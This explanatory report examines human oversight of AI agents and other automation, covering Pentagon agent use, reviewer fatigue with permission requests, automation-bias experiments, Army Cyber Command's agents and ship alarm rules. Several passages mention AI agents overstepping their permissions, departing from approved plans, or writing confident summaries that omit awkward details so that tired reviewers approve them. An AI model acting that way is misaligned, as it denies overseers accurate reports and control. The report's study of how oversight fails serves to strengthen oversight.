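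Within five weeks they had built over 103,000 agents and run them in more than 1.1 million sessions, an official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. A session is one use of one agent by one person. The average was about 11 sessions per agent, but popular agents can have thousands a week, so many others must have had very few. People can't learn much about where an agent goes wrong from a handful of uses. The number of agents had passed half a million by November, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored.

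The agents mostly do staff paperwork. Popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation requires. Others describe images or analyse financial data. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* (2026) also lists summaries of action items and submissions for awards.

DoD's safeguard for the drafting agents is that the user should review the output before submitting it. This works as an approval step as long as the agent can only draft, because the report isn't submitted until the user sends it. The user may also be well placed to catch errors. An officer who took part in an exercise can notice that the after-action report leaves out a radio failure, while a colonel who reads the report later can't. A colleague who uses the agent to write up an exercise he didn't attend would still have to approve the report, but he wouldn't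 know enough to notice the omission.

The official who spoke to Breaking Defense cited the platform's security authorisation as evidence of control. That authorisation covers how the platform protects unclassified information, so an agent on the platform can still write a bad staff estimate.

Training could help users spot such errors, but officials have talked about it mainly as a way to get more people using the platform. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, Maj. Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, called training "really the key." He wanted Marines to feel comfortable with the technology and know how to use it, but being comfortable with an agent does not ensure that they know which mistakes to look for.

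The review also takes time. Breaking Defense's official gave an average of 180,000 sessions a week, which TechRadar's *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* converts to around 25,000 a day. At two minutes' checking each:

25,000 × 2 minutes = 50,000 minutes ≈ 830 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts, every day

No central office could take on this work without a large new staff. If users review their own drafts, each spends two minutes per session, which hardly anyone would notice. Review on this scale therefore has to stay with the people who asked for the drafts, and their superiors have to leave them time for it. Two minutes may be enough for an award submission, but a staff estimate full of figures might need 15. If every session took that long, the total would be about 780 shifts a day.

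Agents will often save more time than approval takes. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads DoD's generative AI task force, told the conference where Lee spoke that one agent had cut the time needed for a type of incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A two-minute check would still leave most of that saving, but it would take longer than the rest of the job, and someone in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

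### Do frequent requests wear reviewers down?

DoD has released little about how its users respond to agents' permission requests, so the best evidence comes from coding agents, which make many such requests in a session. Anthropic's account of building auto mode reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of requests, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People rarely overstate their own carelessness, so the survey may well understate it.

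Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure directly how often people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

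These are very poor results for anyone who relies on an approval gate, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish them. It was promoting auto mode, an automated check that replaces most approval requests and that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. The testers also had little at stake, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. An engineer on her own ship would presumably do better. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but each session contained only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

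Results were more encouraging in Yan's study, which gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, an automated reviewer decided for a second group, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. People who reviewed each action themselves blocked about 60% of the seven, and the automated reviewer blocked about 54%, a difference that could easily be chance in a study this size. Eighteen requests may have been too few to tire the people reviewing them.

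The group with standing rules did worst, blocking only about 40% of unwanted actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133. Seeing fewer requests, about 11 on average instead of 18, did not make this group more careful. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but Yan compared the three designs only as wholes, so the study can't establish the reason.

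Asking people to approve a whole plan instead of each step may help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that do this. Claude Code users reject only 3% of single requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. A planner might well read one page on how the agent will restock the engine room, even if she wouldn't read forty separate orders. The 39% overstates the benefit because many users who reject a plan probably just want the work done differently. The agent also might not follow an approved plan, so the permission limits still matter.

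### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A supervisor who sees that a reviewer approves 97% of requests can't tell whether she is careless or the agent is good. Suppose she answers 100 requests. If three are wrong and she rejects exactly those three, her approval rate is 97% and her catch rate is 100%. If 20 are wrong and she rejects three of them, her approval rate is again 97%, but her catch rate is 15% and 17 errors go through. More generally:

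rejection rate = (share of bad requests × catch rate) + (share of good requests × share of those wrongly rejected)

The supervisor sees only the approval rate, which doesn't show how good the agent's work is or how carefully the reviewer checks it. A low rate, like that of the Navy developers in Dahlgren who rejected about 70% of AI-generated code, is no easier to interpret than a high one. Changes over time are also ambiguous, because approvals rise both when the agent improves and when the reviewer stops reading.

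Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were wrong. Evaluators can plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds, or have another person check a sample of approved requests. The time spent on each request is a clue that is easier to collect. A reviewer who spends two seconds on a 12-line order hasn't read it, whether or not she approves it.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

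Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than its user can follow them, so the user approves actions based on rough signs, such as how fluent an explanation sounds. They also argue that because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice at it and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. They consider these problems more fundamental than reviewer fatigue.

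Approving each action may also create a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals of user approval. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training can unintentionally favour agents that write confident summaries and leave out awkward details, which makes their work even harder to check.

The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper responds that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper accepts that these help, but argues that tired people rarely read them closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper calls this an assumption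 about future systems and notes that present rules still require oversight.

Anthropic's auto mode takes a more practical approach by giving most approvals to an automated check, which doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, so adding their review after the check would have helped very little. But an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. An automated check also needs information about what is normal. Deleting a database is suspicious on any network, but the check can't detect an order for the wrong pump seal unless it has the parts list.

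Mitchell and colleagues seem right about approval requests, where attention falls within a single session. Their case for a lasting loss of skill is weaker, since much of it rests on evidence from other kinds of automation and on early studies of tasks such as essay writing. They acknowledge that the feedback loop is so far only a possibility.

The paper's remedies are worth trying even if only the first part of its argument holds. The planner could write down her own top ten jobs before she sees the software's list, so that its ranking doesn't influence hers. The software could group related orders for one review. A second person, with no interest in finishing quickly, could approve the risky ones. Planted errors need more care on a ship than in an office, because a fake tag-out that someone forgets to remove is dangerous. The paper also warns that tracking review times is a form of surveillance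 and that managers may use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a request open for a minute without reading it.

### When may a task leave human approval?

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026. Its roughly ten members build AI agents for jobs that range from situation reports to network defence. Each agent gets a human job role and a qualification record. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), each agent then trains for the role, goes on a mission "with a human watching", and retrains after mistakes.

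*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board within the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. In October the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that all work still had a human in the loop. According to MeriTalk (2026), the task force considers for each job whether the agent can do it alone or a person still needs to check the work.

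Eubank's description of a human in the loop covers several arrangements. By the do-nothing test, an agent that works while someone watches has a human on the loop. The agents' daily check-ins with the human team come after the work is done, unless the agents wait for them before acting. Eubank also said that an agent did in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, each daily check-in would have to cover about three months of an officer's work, so the humans could look at only a small part of it.

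Eubank wants to loosen the restrictions step by step, and he said in October that none of the agents had "strayed" so far, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That is encouraging but doesn't justify removing an approval step, because it reflects only what the humans noticed. The command would also need to know how much they miss. It could test the agents on cases with known answers and, separately, plant errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

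Showing that an agent has a low error rate takes many cases. If an agent completes 300 independent tasks without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), or about 100 errors in 10,000 tasks. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free tasks of the kind the agent will meet in service.

A command can use its reviewers' catch rate to help decide whether to keep requiring approval for each action. If reviewers find many errors, the agent isn't ready to work alone. If they miss almost all the errors, approval gives little protection, and the command might do better to drop it and have the reviewers spend their time on other checks. It should do so only where limits on the agent's permissions keep the worst mistake tolerable. An agent that sorts alerts may meet that condition long before one that can disconnect a headquarters from the network.

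Any such decision applies only to the version of the agent that the command tested. Eubank's agents retrain when they make mistakes, and each retraining may change how they handle tasks they used to get right. The board would therefore have to repeat at least some of the tests after every retraining, and decide beforehand at what error rate it would restore the gate.

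## How often reviewers accept a wrong recommendation

A command that hasn't measured how often its reviewers catch errors can make a rough estimate from experiments. Since the 1990s, researchers have given people an automated aid that is usually right, made it fail at chosen moments and counted how many people went along with it. The results vary widely, so a repair office's estimate depends on which experiment its work resembles. In one experiment, students followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, while in another, military cadets switched to a wrong answer about one time in twelve.

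### What it takes to catch a wrong recommendation

Suppose the ranking program puts a healthy valve third on the ship's repair list. To catch the error, the planner has to assess the valve's condition herself, notice that the ranking conflicts with her assessment, and trust her assessment enough to move the valve down.

The reviewer needs time and information to form her own view. If she has ten minutes for 1,000 lines, she will read the ranking and little else. If the last inspection report is in a system she can't open, she has nothing to check the ranking against. She also sees the program's answer first, so she may only ask whether third place is reasonable, and she can usually think of a reason why it might be.

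A planner who does open the inspection report may still not notice the conflict. People sometimes look straight at contradictory information without taking it in, particularly if they expect it to agree. If she notices, she has to decide whether she or the program is right, with only a doubt to weigh against a finished list that scores every job. She may also have to justify moving the valve, whereas nobody will ask her to explain why she left the list alone.

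In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to test what affects people's willingness to give up their own answers. Each person looked briefly at ten aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then got advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. People changed their answers 23% of the time.

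Harder rounds, which allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, raised that rate by three to four percentage points. The survey can't separate the effect of time from that of missing information, and people may also have been tired, because the harder rounds always came last. Confidence in one's own answer also mattered. People who got none of five practice rounds right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. Describing the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing added less than two points.

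Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in what people already knew about AI. They estimated that people with the least background in it switched after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners in other subjects. If it holds in a supply office, a short introductory course could at first make reviewers defer to the software more. But the differences are modest, and few people were near the top of the scale.

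These figures count every changed answer, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, which are good uses of the aid. The survey therefore helps to explain what makes people yield, but it doesn't show how often they yield when they shouldn't.

### Students, pilots and a false fire alarm

The best-known measurement of how often people accept a wrong recommendation comes from an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with Mark Burdick of NASA. The 80 participants were students using a basic flight simulator, although later accounts often describe them as flight crews.

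According to Skitka's final report to NASA, the students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do, and the rest relied on the instruments. The researchers warned the students with the aid that it could make mistakes, but said that the instruments were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

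On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. They also missed 41% of the events that the aid didn't announce, while students without an aid missed only 3% of them.

Skitka told Aviation Today (2000) that people like to take shortcuts. The magazine adds that people tend to make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer. The data fit this explanation fairly well, because students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Overrating the aid doesn't explain the errors, because on average the students thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

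Professional pilots also acted on a false warning, despite having more experience than the students in the laboratory. Aviation Today describes trials from the same line of research in which pilots flew simulated flights. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system falsely announced a fire, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that this message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer not to shut the engine down.

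The trials show that people who know the right procedure and can state it don't always follow it. They don't show that professionals catch almost nothing. It can make sense for a pilot to believe a fire alarm, because ignoring a real fire may lose the aircraft, while a pilot who shuts down an engine needlessly will usually land safely. A planner has no such reason to believe that a valve belongs in third place.

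In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs that they had expected but that had not been there. A planner who says she checked the inspection report before approving the list may likewise be honest but wrong, so her account is weak evidence that she checked it.

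### What the West Point cadets did differently

The most encouraging results come from 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the aircraft task in May 2025 for *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The paper compares them with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide to wing and tail shapes.

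When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% in the civilian group. These figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The study also reports lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which include rounds in which the AI was right and this error was impossible.

The 8.3% switching rate counts only cadets who changed their answer to match the AI's wrong recommendation. Some had already chosen the same wrong answer and had no reason to switch, so the rate doesn't mean that cadets caught nearly 92% of the errors. The cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds. If their first answers in the main task were equally good, they gave up about 11% of the right answers that the AI contradicted. The same calculation gives about 35% for the civilians, who were right in only 52% of practice rounds. These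 estimates are rough, since the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the true gap between the groups may be wider than the published one.

The cadets were better at the task than the civilians and more sceptical of AI. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. The cadets also responded more to the description of the aid, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told it was extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. This difference had little effect on the civilians.

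Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it in 2025. The researchers argue that the average person's knowledge of AI changed little in that time, but that seems unlikely for university-educated people in their early twenties. In their data, knowing more about AI also didn't predict who would resist wrong advice. The two groups may also have differed in effort. The civilians scored 52% in the practice round, barely better than guessing, so many of them may not have been trying. The cadets took part for a little course credit, and only 45% of those invited completed the survey.

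Identifying aircraft also differs from reviewing a repair list. The cadets always gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and the evidence was in one picture with a guide. A planner sees the ranking first, and her evidence is spread over maintenance records, none of which shows that third place is wrong. The survey chose at random whether the advice was right, so the cadets saw far more bad advice than the 2% on the imaginary ship. Rarer errors may be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

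On the other hand, a planner probably knows pumps better than a cadet knows wing tips, and she can spend more than ten seconds on a job that worries her. The experiment shows that trained people can resist bad advice when they have already committed to an answer and can see the evidence. It didn't measure how often reviewers catch errors in paperwork. It also couldn't test for omission errors, such as the overlooked pump in 700th place, because the survey always prompted the cadets to look at an aircraft.

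### Experts who review a language model's work

Language models produce output that is much longer and more varied than an alarm or a friend-or-enemy label, and there is little evidence so far on how well professionals check such output in their own field. Neither Anthropic's nor Yan's test of people approving an agent's actions involved people responsible for real work.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to office work. They ran workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked a language model's grading of tests in their own subjects. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

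Many participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about more selective methods, such as learning where the model tended to award points unjustly, or making sure borderline cases got a fair grade. They also wanted a clearer account of what they were responsible for and how the AI had reached its grades. The researchers wanted to learn how to design better software for reviewers, so the workshops don't show what share of errors participants caught, and the selective methods may not find more errors even though participants felt better about them.

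Still, the participants' frustration is relevant to the planner, who has even less time. She has ten minutes for 1,000 jobs, or 0.6 seconds each. If she knows the program handles vague job descriptions badly, she could spend the ten minutes on the 20 vaguest. That would make better use of her expertise than skimming the whole list, but she would miss any error in a job with a clear description.

### Why reviewers should also leave correct advice alone

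A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every recommendation, so the catch rate can't be the only measure of her work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can itself introduce errors. They distinguish detecting errors from a more demanding goal, "synergy", in which people correct wrong outputs but rely on right ones. Ideally, they do this well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

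In routine work, correct recommendations greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even a small rate of mistaken corrections can undo a good catch rate:

errors after review = wrong items × (1 − catch rate) + right items × share wrongly changed

The imaginary ship's list has 20 wrong rankings and 980 right ones. If the planner corrects half of the wrong ones but also wrongly changes 2% of the right ones, she removes ten errors and adds nearly 20. The list then has about 30 errors, more than it had before her review. At that rate of correction, her review improves the list only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 1% of the right rankings.

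The result was similar in Skitka's simulator. Students with the aid responded correctly to 5.6 of the 12 events on which it failed, but they also got about five of the other 88 wrong. They got 88.7 of the 100 events right in total, while someone who always obeyed the aid would have got 88. Students without the aid got only 83.7 right, so it was still worth having, but the human check added almost nothing to it. Some of the five errors were probably slow reactions rather than refusals to believe the aid, but they still count as errors.

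Rejecting correct information can also be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct output from the ship's combat system.

Their figures on how often the cadets rejected correct advice are harder to use. They report this outcome in 44.4% of the cadets' trials with AI advice and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But if about half the advice was right, as expected when chance decides, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 of their 516 trials. The 229 reported rejections would be nearly 90% of these. Such a high rate seems plausible only if the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust of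 the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The 44.4% therefore can't be read as the share of needed corrections that the cadets refused.

### How much do the proposed remedies help?

Training has the clearest measured effect. In a second experiment on the same simulator, Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of training. Those told only that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions, and those told that they must check it followed 3.31. Those taught about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59, and only this group did clearly better than the others. It caught 57% of the wrong instructions, compared with 36% for the group told only that they could check.

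This is a useful gain, although even the best group followed more than two in five wrong instructions. The training didn't reduce the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no alert. The students took the test straight after the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through a deployment. Skitka's training only described the kinds of error, and showing reviewers real mistakes made by the tool they use might help more.

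Half the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, but this had no measurable effect on how many wrong instructions they followed. A second crew member didn't help either. In an office, adding a box that says "I have checked this recommendation" would probably do little to prevent reviewers from accepting wrong recommendations.

Military organisations are most likely to try to solve this problem by making people personally accountable. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data. The link may exist because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Putting the planner's name on the repair list may therefore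 do little to improve her review.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice should help, because it ensures that they form their own view. In both aircraft surveys, all participants decided first. Neither survey had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much this helps, but they do show that some people still abandon a right answer. Deciding first is also a lot of work. A planner who ranks all 1,000 jobs herself loses the benefit of the software, so in practice she could do this for only a small part of the list.

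Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Kahn and colleagues, summarising other research, report that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and check it independently. A link to the original job description would probably help the planner more than an explanation, which can repeat the program's misreading.

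Neither aircraft survey tested numerical confidence scores, but the sentence about how much testing the aid had undergone gave cadets similar information. They gave more weight to an aid described as extensively tested, which is sensible if the description is true. But the researchers assigned the description independently of whether the advice was correct, so that aid was no more reliable than the other. A score on each repair job would mislead planners in the same way if the program gave high scores to its mistakes. Before a planner uses the scores to decide which jobs to check, somebody needs to test them on jobs whose correct ranking is known.

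### What a 35% catch rate would mean for the repair list

If the planner caught errors at the same rate as the students in Skitka's first experiment, she would find seven of the 20 wrong rankings each month. The other 13 would stay on the list, which adds up to 156 a year. Training like that in the second experiment might raise the number she finds to about 11 a month, if its effect carried over to her work and lasted.

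The calculation assumes she is about as likely as a student in a simulator to look at the right evidence, notice a conflict and act on it. She may do better, because she knows the ship and doesn't have to steer with a joystick while she checks. She may also do worse, because the students had correct gauges in front of them and their aid failed more often, on 12 events in 100, whereas her program is wrong about two jobs in 100. The 35% also leaves out any correct rankings she wrongly changes.

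The 35% applies to wrong instructions, such as taking apart the healthy valve ranked third. If the planner stops reading at line 50 and nobody checks the pumps in person, she won't catch a failing pump ranked 700th. That case seems closer to the events that the aid didn't announce, of which the students caught 59%, but they had only four gauges and a map to watch, all on one screen.

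## Watching automation while it runs, from engine rooms to AI agents

The students in Skitka's simulator had four gauges to watch, while a large merchant ship's engine room has hundreds of sensors. On many ships the engineers work there by day, check it once more in the evening and go to bed, leaving the engine running with nobody in the room. Unattended engine rooms were common enough by 1971 that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, published safety recommendations for them. They are the oldest fully worked-out case of a human on the loop, and they depend little on anyone staying alert.

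### How an engine room runs with nobody in it

Department of Justice Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces* states the aim of such rules, which is that remote control and monitoring must be as safe as continuous on-site control by watchkeeping engineers. The international rules are part of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, and a U.S. Coast Guard circular dates the main ones to 1 September 1984. They specify what must happen when something goes wrong, but set no maximum number of hours for leaving an engine room unattended.

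Suppose the oil pressure in a ship's generator starts to fall at three in the morning. When it drops below a set limit, an alarm sounds in the control room and in the duty engineer's cabin. The engineer may be asleep, but international watchkeeping rules require him to be on call and immediately available. IACS's *Alarms, remote indications and safeguards for main reciprocating I.C. engines* (2013), a standard from the association of societies that certify ships, requires alarm displays that let an engineer readily identify what has failed.

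Accepting the alarm stops the noise, but under the New Zealand Gazette's *Maritime Safety Regulations* (1989), the light for each fault stays on until someone has corrected the fault.

If the duty engineer sleeps through the alarm and nobody deals with it "within a limited time", SOLAS requires the system to set off a general engineers' alarm. The convention doesn't define that limit, but the certifying societies do, usually setting it at a few minutes. In British law, *Part VIII Boilers and Machinery* (2004) requires the general alarm to be clearly audible in the engineers' accommodation, so it can wake the other engineers too.

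If still nobody comes and the pressure keeps falling, a safety system shuts the generator down. By the do-nothing test this is a good default, because the ship loses the use of the generator but avoids wrecking it. The right default is harder to choose for the main engine, because a ship that loses propulsion near rocks may be in more danger than one with a damaged bearing. SOLAS therefore allows an automatic shutdown of propulsion only where carrying on could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or an explosion.

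The rules also cover failures of the alarm system and of the person who answers it. A fault in the alarm system must, as far as practicable, set off an alarm. IMO's *Recommendation on safety measures for periodically unattended machinery spaces of cargo ships* (1971) called for realistic tests of fire detectors, using simulated smoke or flames under varying engine and ventilation conditions. An engineer who enters the machinery space alone must reset a timer at least every 30 minutes; otherwise, an alarm sounds on the bridge or in the officers' quarters.

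This works because engineers know in advance which readings matter and roughly where the danger begins. When a generator loses oil pressure, the reading crosses a set limit, but a failing pump ranked 700th on a repair list may produce no such reading unless someone has thought of a test for it.

### An alarm that checks whether the officer is awake

A ship's engineers can sleep because an alarm will wake them, but the officer on the bridge has to stay awake, often alone and in the dark, while the autopilot steers. IMO's *Performance standards for a bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS)* describe a device that detects when an officer has fallen ill, fallen asleep or otherwise become unable to act.

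After a quiet period of 3 to 12 minutes, a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer doesn't press a reset button within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds there. After another 15 seconds, an alarm loud enough to wake the master or a back-up officer sounds where they are, and 90 seconds later it reaches other crew members who could help. Larger ships may extend that last delay to three minutes to give the master time to reach the bridge.

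At the longest setting, 12.5 minutes can pass between the officer's last reset and the master's alarm. A ship at 20 knots covers just over four nautical miles in that time. At the shortest setting, it covers just over one nautical mile, but the officer has to press the button up to 20 times an hour.

The standard includes rules against some ways of cheating. Reset buttons may only be in places with a proper view out, holding one down doesn't extend the quiet period, and only the master may change the period or switch the system off. But the standard still allowed one weak option, an automatic mode in which the alarm ran only while the autopilot was on. Lloyd's Register reports that IMO later issued interim guidance against using that mode. According to the seafarers' reference site Cult of Sea, SOLAS requires the alarm to be on whenever the ship is under way at sea.

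The device can show that an officer is conscious, but he could press the button every few minutes while reading his phone. IMO also accepts resets from other bridge equipment if the equipment can register "physical activity and mental alertness". This is somewhat better evidence, because someone adjusting the radar is probably looking at it. If an office made the person monitoring an AI agent click "still here" every ten minutes, it would learn almost nothing about whether he was reading the agent's work. Resetting the timer when he opens a case and records a decision would work better.

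### What navies use instead

Warships are generally exempt from SOLAS. Some navies use the Naval Ship Code, a NATO publication that adapts the convention's approach for warships, and several certifying societies publish their own naval rules. The code and these rules bind a navy only if it adopts them.

The US Navy relies mainly on people standing watch. On a destroyer, an engineering officer of the watch supervises the plant from a central control station while other sailors go round the machinery and take readings. Several people stand watch on the bridge, so a colleague should notice if the officer in charge falls asleep. A destroyer has enough people for this because it carries a large crew to fight the ship and repair damage. An office that gives an agent its overnight paperwork doesn't have those extra people, so the merchant engine room is probably the better model for it.

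### IMO's code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, IMO adopted a safety code for cargo ships that software or people ashore can operate. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* is voluntary and excludes warships and naval auxiliaries. It took effect on 1 July for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives July 2030 as the latest expected date for adopting a binding version, which would enter into force in January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

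Under the code, the people responsible for running the ship should be able to understand the system's output, supervise the system, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. A human master remains responsible at all times but may work ashore if nobody is on board. Supervisors should get "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control. They should always be able and prepared to take over from the software "without risk to the outcome of the task".

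Hardly any human supervisor could meet that last provision all the time. The code adds that watch duties should be designed to keep people attentive, but it doesn't explain how. Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on how people and automation interact, but the committee postponed the matter until countries have experience with the voluntary code.

The provisions on alerts are more practical. If possible, each situation should produce only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. The operator in charge of the task should handle the alert, though other stations may display it. The code builds on IMO's existing concept for bridge alerts. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports that Alasdair Wishart, of the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology, wants IMO to write separate standards for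 engine-room alarms because he believes putting them under the bridge rules would endanger seafarers. The bridge officer is beside the alarm, while the engineer may be asleep several decks away.

Under the code, a ship that can no longer operate within its limits should notify its operators and enter a "fallback state" that its designers have defined and tested. If a security incident cuts communication, the ship should stay in a suitable fallback state until someone restores secure control. A purchasing agent could similarly suspend its orders when it loses contact with the parts database.

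### The AI lookout for five destroyers

On 22 October 2026, the software company Applied Intuition announced a contract to put an AI lookout system on five of the US Navy's Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. The Navy hasn't named the ships. The Vanguard USA cites a Breaking Defense report that the contract is worth $25 million.

The Intelligent Perception System uses shipboard cameras and infrared sensors to detect vessels, classify them and follow their movements. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports that the watchstander on the bridge gets visual overlays marking the vessels, and an alert when one is on a potentially dangerous course. The crew in the combat information centre, who build the ship's picture of its surroundings, will also see the vessels' types and predicted movements.

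The international collision rules, which apply to warships, settle much of what remains the watchstander's job, though the published accounts don't set it out. Every vessel must keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means. Cameras don't pick up fog signals, and the published accounts mention detecting vessels but not floating containers or people in the water. A watchstander would also have to judge whether an alert was right and report it to the officer of the deck, who decides whether to turn.

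Cameras that alert the crew could still be valuable as a second lookout. In 2017 the USS *Fitzgerald*, a destroyer of this class, collided with a container ship, and seven sailors died. The Navy's investigation found that the lookouts had been watching only the port side, while the danger was to starboard. An alert might have made someone check the starboard side, but it might also encourage later crews to rely on the cameras instead of keeping watch themselves.

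It isn't clear how much experience crews have with such alerts. DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026) describes the prototype as a way to collect data at sea. In March, Applied Intuition (2026) said the prototype also detected objects in real time and displayed overlays to operators. But The Vanguard USA's report on the October contract describes a prototype that collected thousands of hours of data and ran no production AI on the ships.

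Two features of the new system could make its mistakes harder to catch. The company can send new versions to ships at sea, so what a watchstander knows about the system's blind spots may go out of date during a deployment. The system also records the vessels it detects, which reduces the tedious work of copying entries from paper logs, but a person copying a log sometimes notices that a ship is missing from it.

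The accounts of the contract give no figures for how often the system misses a vessel or raises a false alarm. Those figures alone wouldn't be enough to judge how far to trust an alert, because that also depends on how often real danger occurs.

### Why most alarms can be false when the detector is good

Suppose a machine develops one fault per 1,000 hours of running. Its alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off falsely in 1% of the hours without one. In 1,000 hours, the alarm will detect 0.99 faults on average and produce about 10 false alarms (999 × 0.01):

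share of alarms that are real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9.99) ≈ 9%

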